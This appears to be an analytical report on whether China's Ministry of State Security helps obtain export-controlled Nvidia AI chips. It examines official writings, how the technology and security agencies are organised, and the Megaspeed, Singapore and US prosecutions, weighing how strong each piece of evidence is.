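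Chen next warns about hacking. He cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI is speeding up the discovery of software flaws and the writing of malicious code, and he fears for the systems that run China's critical infrastructure. Martin points out that Chen does not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen also does not discuss how China uses AI in its own hacking operations, which Beijing routinely denies conducting.

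His third concern is leaks. According to JRJ's text, Chen believes foreign intelligence services use AI to gather Chinese state data, trade secrets and personal information. He also blames Chinese users who put sensitive material into foreign AI products. He mentions an open-source AI agent nicknamed "lobster" (龙虾), which became a craze in China in the first half of 2026 and could let an outsider take control of a user's device.

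The last two risks are opaque or biased algorithms in public administration and the use of AI in war. As an example of the second, Chen cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which AI helped combine intelligence and identify targets. He had used the same example in April.

These are mainly the fears of an agency that guards a state, and they support a protective reading of "counter-blockade". They also give that agency a reason to want chips. If American models can find flaws in Chinese software faster than Chinese engineers can, China's defenders need models of similar strength, and training those takes a great deal of computing power. Chen does not draw this conclusion when he describes the hacking risk, but a security official easily could. Defensive motives are therefore not evidence against an effort to acquire processors.

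### Joske's reading

Several parts of the April article support Alex Joske's view that Chen was telling the Party leadership and the ministry's staff to treat AI competition with the United States as a lasting top priority. Chen writes that technological competition between the great powers has entered its most critical period, one of "close-quarters combat" in the Sinocism translation. He asks state security organs to draw up five-year plans for their key fields, so he is looking well beyond a single crisis. He also gives blockades a separate item in a list previously used to set out the ministry's duties.

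The consultancy Trivium China comes to a similar view in *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026), a note it published on the same day as the article. Trivium calls the sixth threat "the great power technology contest". It also highlights Chen's wish to move security work from reacting to events towards shaping them, and takes this to mean that Beijing will keep building leverage over others.

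Joske's claim that AI competition is a "top priority" may be a little strong. Chen writes that political security comes first, and he puts it at the top of both the April and September lists. He puts blockades last among the six struggles. He also does not name the United States in the counter-blockade sentence, though most Chinese readers would know which country he meant. It is safer to say that AI competition has joined the ministry's lasting priorities, behind the survival of Party rule.

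The article also reached people outside the two audiences Joske mentions. In May, the Party propaganda department of Huazhong University of Science and Technology reprinted it as study material. The instructions to innovate and to guard against foreign thieves are the most useful part for scientists at a technical university, who can follow both without knowing about secret operations.

Joske's view is compatible with the protective reading, because an agency can treat AI as a lasting priority and still spend most of its effort on defence. An officer acting on the message could look for spies in a Chinese chip company, study Nvidia's suppliers or help an importer get processors past customs. Chen's published instructions clearly cover looking for spies and arguably cover studying suppliers. The only evidence so far of help for importers comes from the unnamed officials.

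## How the technology effort is organised and what is assigned to the intelligence ministry

Ding Xuexiang, who runs China's technology policy for Xi, and Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security (MSS), answer to different Party bodies. No public document shows either taking orders from the other. If Xi's drive for self-reliance led to the MSS working group on chips, either technology officials passed an instruction to security officials or Chen acted without one.

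### From Xi to the laboratories

Party leaders created the Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023. It is the highest authority on science policy, reports directly to the Politburo and has jurisdiction over the Ministry of Science and Technology, according to *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (Qian, 2023).

The *Plan for the Reform of Party and State Institutions* (2023), published by the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China and the State Council, makes the commission responsible for considering major science strategies, choosing the state's most important research tasks, planning the network of national laboratories and coordinating military with civilian research. The science ministry serves as the commission's office. The plan also abolished four older committees and left the provinces to set up counterparts to the commission.

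Beijing openly presented the reform as partly an answer to foreign pressure. Xiao Jie, then secretary-general of the State Council, explained it to the legislature on 7 March 2023, five months after Washington announced its chip controls. Xiao cited international competition in technology and "external containment and suppression", and said China had to coordinate its scientific forces better to master key core technologies.

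The commission shares the work with ministries and the State Council. The reform moved planning for high-tech industry to the industry ministry and the recruitment of foreign experts to the labour ministry. According to Naughton (2023), the science ministry in return gained more power to oversee the whole "innovation chain". The State Council still issues its own plans, such as "AI Plus" in August 2025, which Cowhig calls an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government and research.

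Goodrich (2024), in *Reading the Tea Leaves on China’s New Central Science and Technology Commission*, relied mostly on remarks by ministries and local governments to piece together how the commission's decisions are passed down. The commission's office approved a laboratory in Xinjiang for very deep oil exploration. It also reviews a national research programme with the finance ministry, and ministries report on their projects twice a year. The commission itself approved a large project on deep underground exploration and mining. Its provincial counterparts, which probably mirror its concerns, focus mostly on bottleneck technologies and Party leadership over science.

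Huawei seems to organise much of the work on chips. In a December 2025 investigation carried by Daily Sabah, Reuters reported that the company coordinates a web of companies and state research institutes with thousands of engineers. This secret effort produced the lithography prototype in Shenzhen and is part of a semiconductor strategy that, according to Chinese state media, Ding runs. A company in Huawei's position knows which machines, parts and designs China lacks. A list of them would be very useful to an intelligence service, but Reuters did not report that Huawei gave one to the MSS.

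### Why the commission says little, and where Ding goes

The Party did not announce the commission's first meeting. Outsiders learned of it in July 2023, when the science ministry mentioned on its website that staff had studied the "spirit" of the meeting, according to South China Morning Post's *Mystery around China's new science and tech body a sign of secrecy* (2023). Goodrich later found signs that the commission meets about every three months. One ministry, Natural Resources, has disclosed its membership, but the full list of members remains secret.

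Analysts gave the newspaper several reasons for this. Sun Yutao, a professor at Dalian University of Technology, recalled that heavy publicity for the industrial plan "Made in China 2025" had alarmed Washington, and said Beijing was also worried about espionage. Others pointed to the commission's possible links with the military. Chen Daoyin, a political scientist, compared it to the 1950s programme that gave China nuclear bombs and missiles, and expected secrecy partly to keep the scientists safe.

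These are all plausible reasons for a technology planning body to be secretive, even if it has no role in spying. The Party has also withheld its general science plan for 2021 to 2035. The commission's secrecy is therefore almost no evidence that it gives orders to intelligence officers.

Ding himself has become easier to follow. In 2023 outsiders could only guess who led the commission. On 26 January 2026 the state news agency openly gave his title as director when he addressed a national science conference, in Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026). His later appearances covered most of the chain from basic research to data centres:

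- In early May he toured Fujian, Shanghai and Beijing. On 7 May he visited the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and during the tour he urged leading technology companies to make original breakthroughs, according to gov.cn (2026).
- He also visited Huawei's chip laboratory and met the company's founder, Ren Zhengfei, according to an automated digest of Central News Agency's *Ding Xuexiang Investigates Huawei Chip Basic Technology Laboratory* (2026).
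- On 17 May he was in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, at an AI computing centre run by a large telecoms company. He called for stronger central planning of a national computing network, in a Xinhua report on the China Daily site.
- On 9 July he told members of the two national academies to use the new system for mobilising resources nationwide to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies, as reported in Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026).

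In 2024 Goodrich found almost no public reference to the commission in connection with chips or AI, and assumed that it worked on both behind closed doors. The 2026 trips make that assumption much more likely to be correct, because they show that the commission's director, Ding, deals with both. They do not quite prove it, because Ding is also a vice-premier and may have been acting in that role. Xinhua introduced him by that title in May and July.

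On these trips, Ding publicly called for more invention and better planning. The accounts do not mention intelligence officials or restricted foreign chips. But because he is responsible for the national computing network, he must know roughly how many advanced processors it lacks, which gives him a reason to want more of them by any means that works.

### The security chain

Intelligence work has a separate line of command. Xi chairs the Central National Security Commission, a Party body announced in 2013. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 gives the Party's central security leadership, in practice this commission, the power to set intelligence policy and coordinate the agencies. The MSS is under the commission, though it is formally a ministry of the State Council. The Party commission for police and courts also supervises the MSS.

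The security commission also publishes little about its work. Its first known meeting after the 2022 Party Congress took place in May 2023, and one of the documents it approved dealt with public education about security (Greitens 2025, *Counter-Espionage and State Security*). Any decision on AI chips would probably have stayed secret.

The Ministry of State Security (MSS), which would carry out such a decision, has changed a good deal under Xi. According to Greitens, Xi had reason to distrust the ministry when he took power. Authorities had reportedly broken up a network of American informants shortly before, some of them inside the MSS, and a security chief whom Xi later purged was rumoured to have had great influence there. Xi responded with purges, reorganisation and campaigns for political discipline. Chen directed one of those campaigns before he became minister.

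The reorganisation of 2016 and 2017 matters most for a national chip campaign. Before it, a provincial state security bureau answered both to the ministry and to local Party officials, who controlled its staff numbers and most of its budget. The reform put the bureaus under "vertical leadership", which appears to have moved the power to appoint and supervise their leaders to the ministry. Edward Schwarck, an analyst whom Greitens quotes, calls these changes the most important in China's civilian intelligence system since 1983.

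Provincial and city bureaus do much of the ministry's foreign work, and the minister can now make chips a priority for all of them. Beijing controls careers and budgets in the bureaus but does not necessarily approve each operation. A bureau chief who hopes for promotion may pursue whatever the minister praises without waiting for an order.

Most of the new legal powers concern security inside China. The 2023 revision of the 2014 Counter-Espionage Law widened the definition of espionage and the range of possible targets. Around that time, Chinese authorities detained employees of several foreign companies and made business data harder to obtain. A stricter law on state secrets took effect in May 2024. These laws make it easier to stop information leaving China, but they do not help the country obtain processors from abroad.

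The ministry also became more public. It opened an account on the messaging app WeChat on 31 July 2023, published spy-themed comics and asked citizens to report suspects. Chen had advocated this kind of publicity in his previous job. His articles on AI and blockades are part of a wider effort to publicise the ministry, so their prominence is weaker evidence about secret operations than it would be if the ministry still kept silent.

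According to Greitens's study, Chen told newly appointed bureau heads at a training course in September 2024 to develop eight leadership qualities, including scientific and technological literacy. The timing fits a chip campaign that was under way by late 2024, but the instruction would make just as much sense for an agency that runs large hacking operations and worries about being hacked.

Greitens also gives an example that suggests coordination is not always smooth. In March 2024, while Premier Li Qiang and other officials were courting foreign investors at a forum in Beijing, the MSS warned online about spying by foreign consultancies. Either the economic and security officials had not coordinated their messages, or the ministry did not mind contradicting its own government.

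### Where the two chains meet

Xi, who leads the Party and chairs the security commission, is the obvious link between the two sides. Ding, who sits on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, outranks Chen, who belongs only to the much larger Central Committee. But Chen was a senior aide to Xi in Zhejiang, and in 2015 and 2016 he was a deputy director in the office of Xi's commission on reform (then called a leading group). He could plausibly take an assignment from Xi, or suggest one, without going through Ding.

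No public document known so far gives the MSS a role under the technology commission. The founding clause in the 2023 reform plan does not mention an intelligence agency, but it also names no member ministry except the science ministry, so the omission is only weak evidence that the MSS has no role. A security official could be a member of the commission.

The evidence of a military link is firmer. In September 2023 the science ministry and nine other bodies issued rules on research ethics with the new commission's agreement. The ten included the Central Military Commission's science and technology arm, which a source familiar with science policy had told the South China Morning Post might come under the new commission. The MSS did not co-sign, but a spy agency would not normally help write rules on matters such as animal experiments.

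The summaries of the Times article do not specify what is assigned to the MSS either. 陳 comes closest, writing that the commission coordinates ministries, of which the MSS is one, along with companies and research institutes.

Chen may not have needed an order from Ding. The National Security Law of 2015 makes the development of core technologies in important fields part of national security, and it authorises state security agencies to collect intelligence related to national security. An official could combine the two provisions and conclude that studying the foreign chip industry is already the ministry's job, though it would be harder to read them as covering smuggling.

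The two chains can also meet far below the central government. Xu Yanjun, the Jiangsu MSS officer whom a US jury convicted in 2021, used an aeronautics university in Nanjing that belongs to the industry ministry. The university invited a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk in 2017, and Xu then cultivated him as a source. An intelligence bureau and a research institution were working together on a technology China wanted. This was six years before the technology commission existed, which is a reason to doubt that the MSS needed the commission to tell it what to pursue.

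### What companies and citizens owe the intelligence services

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for such help. Article 12 lets them form cooperative relationships with people and organisations and assign them tasks. Anyone who obstructs lawful intelligence work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases.

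Foreign governments often read Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law as a duty to spy on request, which Beijing disputes. In February 2019, during the argument over Huawei's telecoms equipment, the senior diplomat Yang Jiechi said Chinese law does not require companies to collect intelligence. The law does contain limits, including a requirement to respect people's lawful rights, and it does not say plainly whether the duty applies to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. These limits protect a company only if it can enforce them against the Ministry of State Security, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese court taking its side.

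In the chip allegation, officials told the Times that the intelligence services were helping companies, whereas the law obliges companies to help the intelligence services. Article 12 could cover a trading firm that gives an officer a cover job or passes on what it learns about Nvidia's distributors, but it does not order anyone to smuggle. Because the duty applies to every Chinese company, it is not evidence that a particular importer ever worked with the ministry. Joske also says that some sources do not know whom they serve, which makes the duty even less important, since nobody has to compel people who do not know they are helping.

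### Four kinds of work

Intelligence work on chips can mean buying or smuggling hardware, stealing secrets, reading published research or guarding Chinese inventions. Different bodies do these jobs, and the evidence for them varies a lot. In the table, "published" means Chinese laws, official texts or public records show the role. "Reported" means journalists attribute it to sources, and "inferred" means it is deduced from other facts.

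| Work | Who does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring goods | Companies, universities and military institutes that buy chips | Published |
| Acquiring goods | The MSS working group, by helping buyers and smugglers | Reported |
| Collecting secrets | The MSS and military intelligence, as a general duty | Published |
| Collecting secrets | The MSS working group, on the chip industry | Reported |
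| Collecting secrets | Industry planners, by telling the MSS what they lack | Inferred |
| Analysing open sources | Science and technology information institutes | Published |
| Analysing open sources | The same institutes, by passing unanswered questions to the MSS | Inferred |
| Protecting technology | The MSS, the state secrets bureau and the commerce ministry | Published |

Chinese buyers can look for chips without the help of an intelligence service. In January 2024 Reuters found public tender documents showing that Chinese universities and military bodies had obtained small numbers of restricted Nvidia processors since the controls began. The sellers were mostly little-known Chinese suppliers. The documents do not show who brought the chips into the country.

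Collecting secrets is a normal function of the MSS, and the National Intelligence Law allows it to operate inside and outside China. Military intelligence has the same general powers and a strong interest in chips, but the summaries of the Times article do not mention military intelligence.

Much of what planners want to know is public. China has had an institute for following foreign science since 1956, now called the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China and run by the science ministry. Its staff work more like librarians and analysts than spies. Along with staff at similar institutes in the provinces and in industry, they read foreign journals, patents, standards and company reports and summarise them for researchers and officials.

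Some of the confusion comes from the word 情报 (*qingbao*), which can mean either "information" or "intelligence". The institute used it in its name until 1992, when it switched to a word that means only "information". If a translation of an older document renders *qingbao* as "intelligence", readers can mistake a patent library for a branch of the MSS.

In *Research on National Competitive Intelligence in Science and Technology Security*, Xu Zonghuang and Shi Jin (2026) of Nanjing University argue that science information bodies should shift back from "information" to "intelligence". They want a system that starts from the state's needs, decides what to study and for whom, and covers the factors that hold back Chinese technology. This resembles a system for tasking, but it is a proposal by academics. They were still arguing for it in January 2026, which suggests the open institutes did not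 yet work this way, at least not consistently.

The institutes still matter to the technology commission. According to Goodrich, the commission's office circulates reports on scientific developments at home and abroad to members and ministries. Open-source analysts could write most of such a report on the chip industry. If a planner also wanted to know a manufacturer's unpublished production yield (the share of its chips that work), that would be a question for spies. No public record shows anyone passing such a question to them.

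Protection is the best-documented part of the work. It includes the counter-espionage duties Chen has described in print, and the ministry has released a few figures on it. Greitens cites a vice-minister, Dong Jingwei, who said in 2021 that economic and financial spying cases had increased sevenfold in five years. That could reflect more foreign spying, more Chinese investigators or a broader definition of spying. The secrets bureau polices classified research, and the commerce ministry licenses exports of sensitive technology such as rare earth processing.

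### What documented tasking looks like

Soviet files are an example of the kind of paperwork missing here. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who handled stolen Western technology and whom the French code-named Farewell, gave French intelligence about 4,000 secret documents. With these and related intelligence, Western governments could trace a request for technology from the factory that submitted it to the spy who filled it.

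A Soviet industrial ministry that wanted an American chip-testing machine, for example, sent a request to the Military-Industrial Commission in Moscow. The commission chose which requests to fund, put them into a collection plan, and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence or civilian bodies that dealt with foreigners. When the goods or documents arrived, the ministry reported how much time and money they had saved. According to a 1985 US government report, there were more than 3,500 requests a year, and Soviet collectors met about a third of them.

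The Chinese technology commission could play the same role as the Soviet one, since it sets research priorities and coordinates military and civilian science, but this does not prove that similar documents exist. A Chinese equivalent of the Farewell papers would be a request for a particular processor or design, naming the organisation that wanted it and the agency assigned to get it. No such request for AI chips has become public.

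The closest Chinese material concerns hacking. In February 2024 someone leaked internal files from i-Soon, a private company that broke into foreign computer systems for Chinese police and state security offices. US prosecutors charged several of its employees the following year, alleging that i-Soon carried out some intrusions at the request of the MSS or the police, and others on its own initiative before looking for a buyer. It allegedly sold or offered stolen data to at least 43 MSS and police bureaus. Chip smuggling could work the same way, with the MSS commissioning some deals and traders bringing it others. That would leave far fewer written orders than the Soviet system did.

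## What the known chip cases show about the ministry's part

No order to the MSS about AI chips has become public. Published US charges over the chip trade do not name the ministry, as 范 observed, and neither does the Singapore police's list of charges in their main chip case. US officials have linked Alice Huang, a prominent figure in the trade, to the ministry, but neither the United States nor Singapore has charged her with a crime.

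### Megaspeed and Alice Huang

The Jerusalem Post's *Alice Huang associate linked to Nvidia chip smuggling network* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into the origins of Megaspeed, the company that rents out time on Nvidia chips. Huang, her business partner Kang Wei and an associate, Li Ming, acquired the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese video-game company and renamed it Megaspeed. In November 2023 Megaspeed joined Nvidia's programme for cloud partners, which gave it priority in buying the newest chips. It had told Nvidia that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was its "anchor customer".

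Megaspeed put servers in Malaysia that Alibaba used remotely, which US rules allowed at the time. The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November 2026, so similar rentals may now need a licence. But the Journal also reported that Megaspeed sent some servers to Century Litong, a company in Shanghai, which would have broken the export controls. A company founded by Huang and Kang was a major shareholder in Century Litong until 2024. If the report is right, at least some of the chips went to a business with close ties to the people who bought them.

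The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after it noticed signs that someone was diverting sensitive chips. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department has since taken over the investigation, which is now criminal, according to *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

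The two departments have promised to pursue Megaspeed for "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", but they have not said that any occurred (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*). Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that Huang left in August 2025.

Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025. It does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police looked for breaches of Singaporean law, mainly false declarations about server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). They found insufficient evidence against Huang but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed. The government has barred her from returning. The inquiry into the company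 and six other people continues.

The police did not investigate her for spying, the ministry told AsiaOne (*Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026), so this result does not clear her of it. The authorities also blamed gaps in the information they had received (Koh, *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*, 2026). They had asked for information on Supermicro, an American server maker, in 2025, but had received little help by November 2026.

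The US officials who accuse Huang of spying told the Times in October 2026 that she had been a source for the MSS and had passed it information. Her access came through a personal relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who is not related to her. Two people familiar with the matter later told Reuters, more cautiously, that US intelligence agencies were still trying to work out her relationship with the ministry. They said the evidence so far suggested she was an "intelligence asset", meaning someone who shared information, rather than a trained spy. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Beijing rejects them.

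Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later. In early December he told Congress that he did not believe he had given Alice Huang confidential information, or that she was a Chinese intelligence asset. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion article, reports that he also said the US government had never given him a defensive briefing, which is a warning to someone whom a foreign service may be targeting. He has an obvious interest in this account, but it could be sincere even if the allegation is true, since a good source does not let the target know.

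The allegation about Alice Huang concerns information, while the one about Megaspeed concerns servers. Together they don't show that the MSS ran Megaspeed's chip trade, because one person can sell chips for money and also tell an intelligence officer what she hears about Nvidia. If the US officials are right, her case supports the claim that the ministry collects intelligence on the chip industry, but it provides much less evidence about whether the ministry helps to smuggle chips.

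### The 3.6 billion dollars

On 20 November, the day before its article on the working group, the Times reported on Chinese government funding that went through companies linked to Huang's family and business associates. It used company filings and a confidential analysis by Strider Technologies, a private intelligence firm that employs former intelligence officers and China specialists. About 3.6 billion dollars had flowed through these companies, according to The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026). The money paid for technology projects, including data centres that received Nvidia chips.

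The Israeli news site ynet, summarising the same report, says some companies in the network co-own a cybersecurity venture with an arm of China's main military electronics group. Others lease servers with Nvidia chips, with financing from a company affiliated with the country's largest maker of military aircraft. The network connected official Nvidia partners, which could buy advanced chips, with projects linked to the Chinese state and its armed forces.

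Most of these links are indirect, and the Times said the research did not establish whether the Chinese military had used any of the data centres' computing power. A defence group's subsidiary may have wanted a cybersecurity business for ordinary commercial reasons. Chinese defence groups are huge conglomerates with many civilian products, and a company that sells computing in China would find it quite hard to avoid dealing with them.

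The 3.6 billion dollars refers to state funding, which could mean a grant, an investment or a contract. It is not the value of smuggled chips. Chinese governments at every level put money into data centres, so state money in a Chinese computing business is normal. The finding shows that public funds helped create demand for the chips, but not that the MSS made a payment. An MSS payment even a thousandth of the size would be much stronger evidence of the ministry's involvement.

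The Financial Times traced the same network through hundreds of filings and more than a dozen sources, and found private interests throughout it. *Alice Huang chip network* (Stanciuc 2026) summarises the newspaper's account. Washington put Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, on its entity list in March 2023. Some of Inspur's Chinese clients then turned to Century Huatong, an online-gaming group that had moved into data centres. People familiar with the plan told the newspaper that it used an offshore shell company presented as a "neocloud", a business that rents out AI computing. The newspaper also reported links to gaming tycoons and to an alleged criminal group in Cambodia. Such people had ample reason to sell chips without an intelligence service's involvement, although a service could still use them.

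### Li Ming and the Singapore fraud case

Li Ming, a Chinese national in his early fifties, is the main person linking Megaspeed to a case that has reached court. Singapore prosecutors first charged him in February 2025. The fullest official account is the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), published on 1 July.

Li allegedly lied to Supermicro twice in November 2023, saying that a Singapore company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers it was buying and lease them to others, and that he was an employee of the company. Police say he controlled it. He also faces a charge of fraudulent trading and two lesser charges, over access to another company's bank account and the conduct of another company's director. In July he and three other defendants had not yet entered pleas, according to *Singapore police say AI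 chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). His lawyers declined to comment to the Journal.

The three others were officers of a separate group of companies, Aperia. Prosecutors accuse them of falsely telling Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that Aperia would be the end user of servers. On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, whose two companies had allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia. That brought the total charged to five people and six companies, none of which is Megaspeed.

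None of these charges depends on where the servers ended up. Prosecutors say Li's servers went to Malaysia and then to a third place, which they have not identified. Everyone involved in the case seems to suspect China, but a Singapore court can convict Li of lying to a supplier without deciding whether any chips reached China or who ordered them.

The link between Li and Megaspeed comes from the Journal, whose sources said he took part in Megaspeed's major business decisions and had a role in other companies that traded Nvidia chips. The two summaries of that report differ. The Hitavada describes a network that helped provide computing capacity to Chinese customers, which could include lawful rentals. The Jerusalem Post calls Li the "linchpin" of companies that smuggled chips, and its headline presents the smuggling as fact. The charges against him cover two sets of statements to one supplier.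 Li may have been central to a much bigger trade, but prosecutors have not accused him of that, and neither summary reports a link between him and the MSS.

### The New York prosecution of March 2026

The largest American case became public on 19 March 2026, when prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded a server manufacturer and sat on its board, the second defendant managed its Taiwan office, and the third was an outside broker. Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor.

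According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the three defendants worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The defendants and their partners then allegedly used false records and dummy equipment to hide that servers had gone on to China. The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment.

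The 2.5 billion dollars is the amount that Company-1 bought, though news reports sometimes treat all of it as smuggled goods. Prosecutors have given a figure for the diversion only for a few weeks, from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least 510 million dollars' worth of servers allegedly went to China. They describe the total diversion as massive but have not published a figure for it, so it could be much higher than 510 million.

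Each defendant faces three conspiracy charges and is presumed innocent. Police arrested Liaw and the broker in California. The Taiwan manager was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Liaw has since resigned from Supermicro's board. The company, which is not a defendant, says the men deceived it too. Its independent directors have opened an investigation with outside lawyers.

The involvement of counterintelligence officials does not necessarily point to spying. The FBI's Counterintelligence and Espionage Division helped announce the charges, and lawyers from the Justice Department's counterintelligence section are assisting with the prosecution. That section also handles export controls, so its involvement is routine. The Justice Department describes the buyers only as customers in China and gives the motive as sales and revenue. 范 also stresses that this case and the Megaspeed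 investigation are separate, although accounts of the working group often mention them together.

### Who paid, who profited and how many chips went

Two other American cases are smaller. In March 2026, prosecutors in Georgia charged three men with conspiring, starting in 2023, to obtain servers with restricted chips, including an order worth more than $100 million. The local US attorney spoke of people who seek "to profit from endangering our security", according to The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site. The men are presumed innocent.

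In Texas, a businessman and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and export offences. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips and had received more than $50 million in transfers from China. This is about as strong as the evidence on payment gets, but the transfers could have come from an AI company, a reseller or a front for an intelligence officer.

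| Case | Who allegedly acted | Who paid | Who gained | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | The company and its controllers | Chinese customers, including Alibaba for lawful rentals | Companies in the network | Under investigation |
| Singapore, Li Ming | Li and Luxuriate Your Life | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Charged |
| Singapore, Aperia | Three officers and three companies | Not fully disclosed | The officers, in part personally | Charged |
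| New York | Two Supermicro employees and a broker | Customers in China, through intermediaries | The manufacturer, in sales | Charged |
| Georgia | Three men | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Charged |
| Texas | A businessman and his company | Senders in China | The businessman and his company | Guilty pleas |

The evidence of profit is much stronger than the evidence about buyers. Singapore police allege that one Aperia officer put about S$38 million (roughly US$29 million) of criminal proceeds towards a house worth S$55 million. The Financial Times concluded that the companies around Huang had made billions by moving Nvidia chips into China. In July 2025 the paper reported that Chinese dealers were selling racks of Nvidia's B200 chips for about 50% more than the US price. Margins that large give traders enough reason to deal in the chips without a patriotic motive or an order from Beijing.

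Profit explains why people sell chips on the black market, but not who all their customers are. A state can buy there just as a private company can, and an intelligence service might find this cheaper than running its own shipments.

Estimates of the whole trade are rough. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a June 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In July 2025 the Financial Times put sales at a billion dollars or more in three months, after Washington tightened its rules on the H20. The opinion article on *The China syndrome* values the restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at ten billion dollars, but it cites no source, and the period covered is unclear.

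An eight-chip server of the type in the New York case costs roughly 300,000 to 500,000 dollars, so 510 million dollars would buy about 1,000 to 1,700 servers, or 8,000 to 14,000 chips. If the allegation is true, one group moved about as many chips in a few weeks as the lowest estimate gives for all of 2024. Trade may have grown in 2025, but the lowest estimate now looks too low.

The ministry's share of the smuggling also cannot be calculated, because estimates of the total vary so widely. If the working group had helped to bring in 10,000 chips in 2024, that would have been all the chips smuggled that year on the lowest estimate and about 7 per cent of them on the median one.

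### Business cover and silence in court

Joske's remark to the Times about business fronts and unwitting sources is the main reason not to conclude from the missing references to the MSS that it wasn't involved. An unwitting source could sell chips to a front company, answer every police question truthfully, and never mention the ministry.

Other cases show that Chinese intelligence does work this way. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in Washington in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of Chinese intelligence. He had set up a fake consultancy, paid Americans to write reports supposedly for clients in Asia, and passed the reports to Chinese intelligence officers. Yeo knew whom he was working for, but the writers did not. A chip broker could likewise take an order from what looks like an ordinary data-centre company without knowing that Chinese intelligence was behind it.

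The Financial Times found that companies in the chip network were not necessarily aware of the full picture. This may mean only that they did not know where the servers would end up or who else was in the chain, which is common in ordinary supply chains. The finding may therefore not support Joske's point, though it sounds similar.

Prosecutors also have reasons to leave the MSS out even when they suspect it was involved. To convict someone of breaking US export controls, they need to show that the defendant knowingly took part in sending restricted goods to China without a licence. They do not have to prove which Chinese organisation wanted the goods. Alleging the ministry's involvement would give the defence another claim to dispute, and the evidence for it might come from intercepted messages or a secret source that the intelligence agencies do not want to reveal in court.

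In most cases where American prosecutors have named the MSS, they have had unusually good evidence. Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer who sought aircraft-engine secrets, in 2018, and investigators obtained material from his phones. The i-Soon charges followed a leak of the company's own files. No comparable evidence about chips has become public.

If the charges in a chip case do not mention the MSS, that is only weak evidence that the ministry was not involved. A reader might start out thinking it equally likely that the MSS did or did not have a hand in a particular deal. If prosecutors would leave the ministry out nine times in ten even when it was involved, its absence from the charges should lower the reader's estimate of its involvement from 50 per cent to about 47. If they would name it half the time, the estimate should fall to 33 per cent. The nine-in-ten figure seems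 closer to the truth for chip cases, because prosecutors need to prove little about the buyer, but nobody has the data to measure it.

Several cases with no mention of the ministry are stronger evidence against its involvement than one, but weaker than they would be if the cases were independent. The same charging habits and reluctance to expose intelligence affect all the American cases, and Singapore's police were looking for fraud.

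Joske's point also does little to support the officials' account. Any trader could be serving the ministry without knowing it, whether or not the working group exists. Because that claim is consistent with any court record, the existing records do not support it.

Prosecutors bring cases only against the smugglers they catch. An operation backed by an intelligence service may be harder to catch, or it may attract more attention from Western counter-intelligence. Even if the MSS had no part in any of the deals in the table, it could still have helped other companies get chips.

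## Why a state that promotes Chinese chips would still seek foreign ones

The MSS allegedly helps bring American AI chips into China while other parts of the government work to keep them out. Xi's idea of self-reliance allows imports, so the two efforts do not completely contradict each other. But a Chinese company with enough Nvidia processors has little reason to buy Huawei's, and Chinese chipmakers need sales to fund their next designs.

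### Beijing's limits on foreign chips

In mid-2025 Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia representatives over suspected security flaws in the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy US rules. They then urged Chinese technology companies to stop ordering Nvidia's China-specific products, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors.

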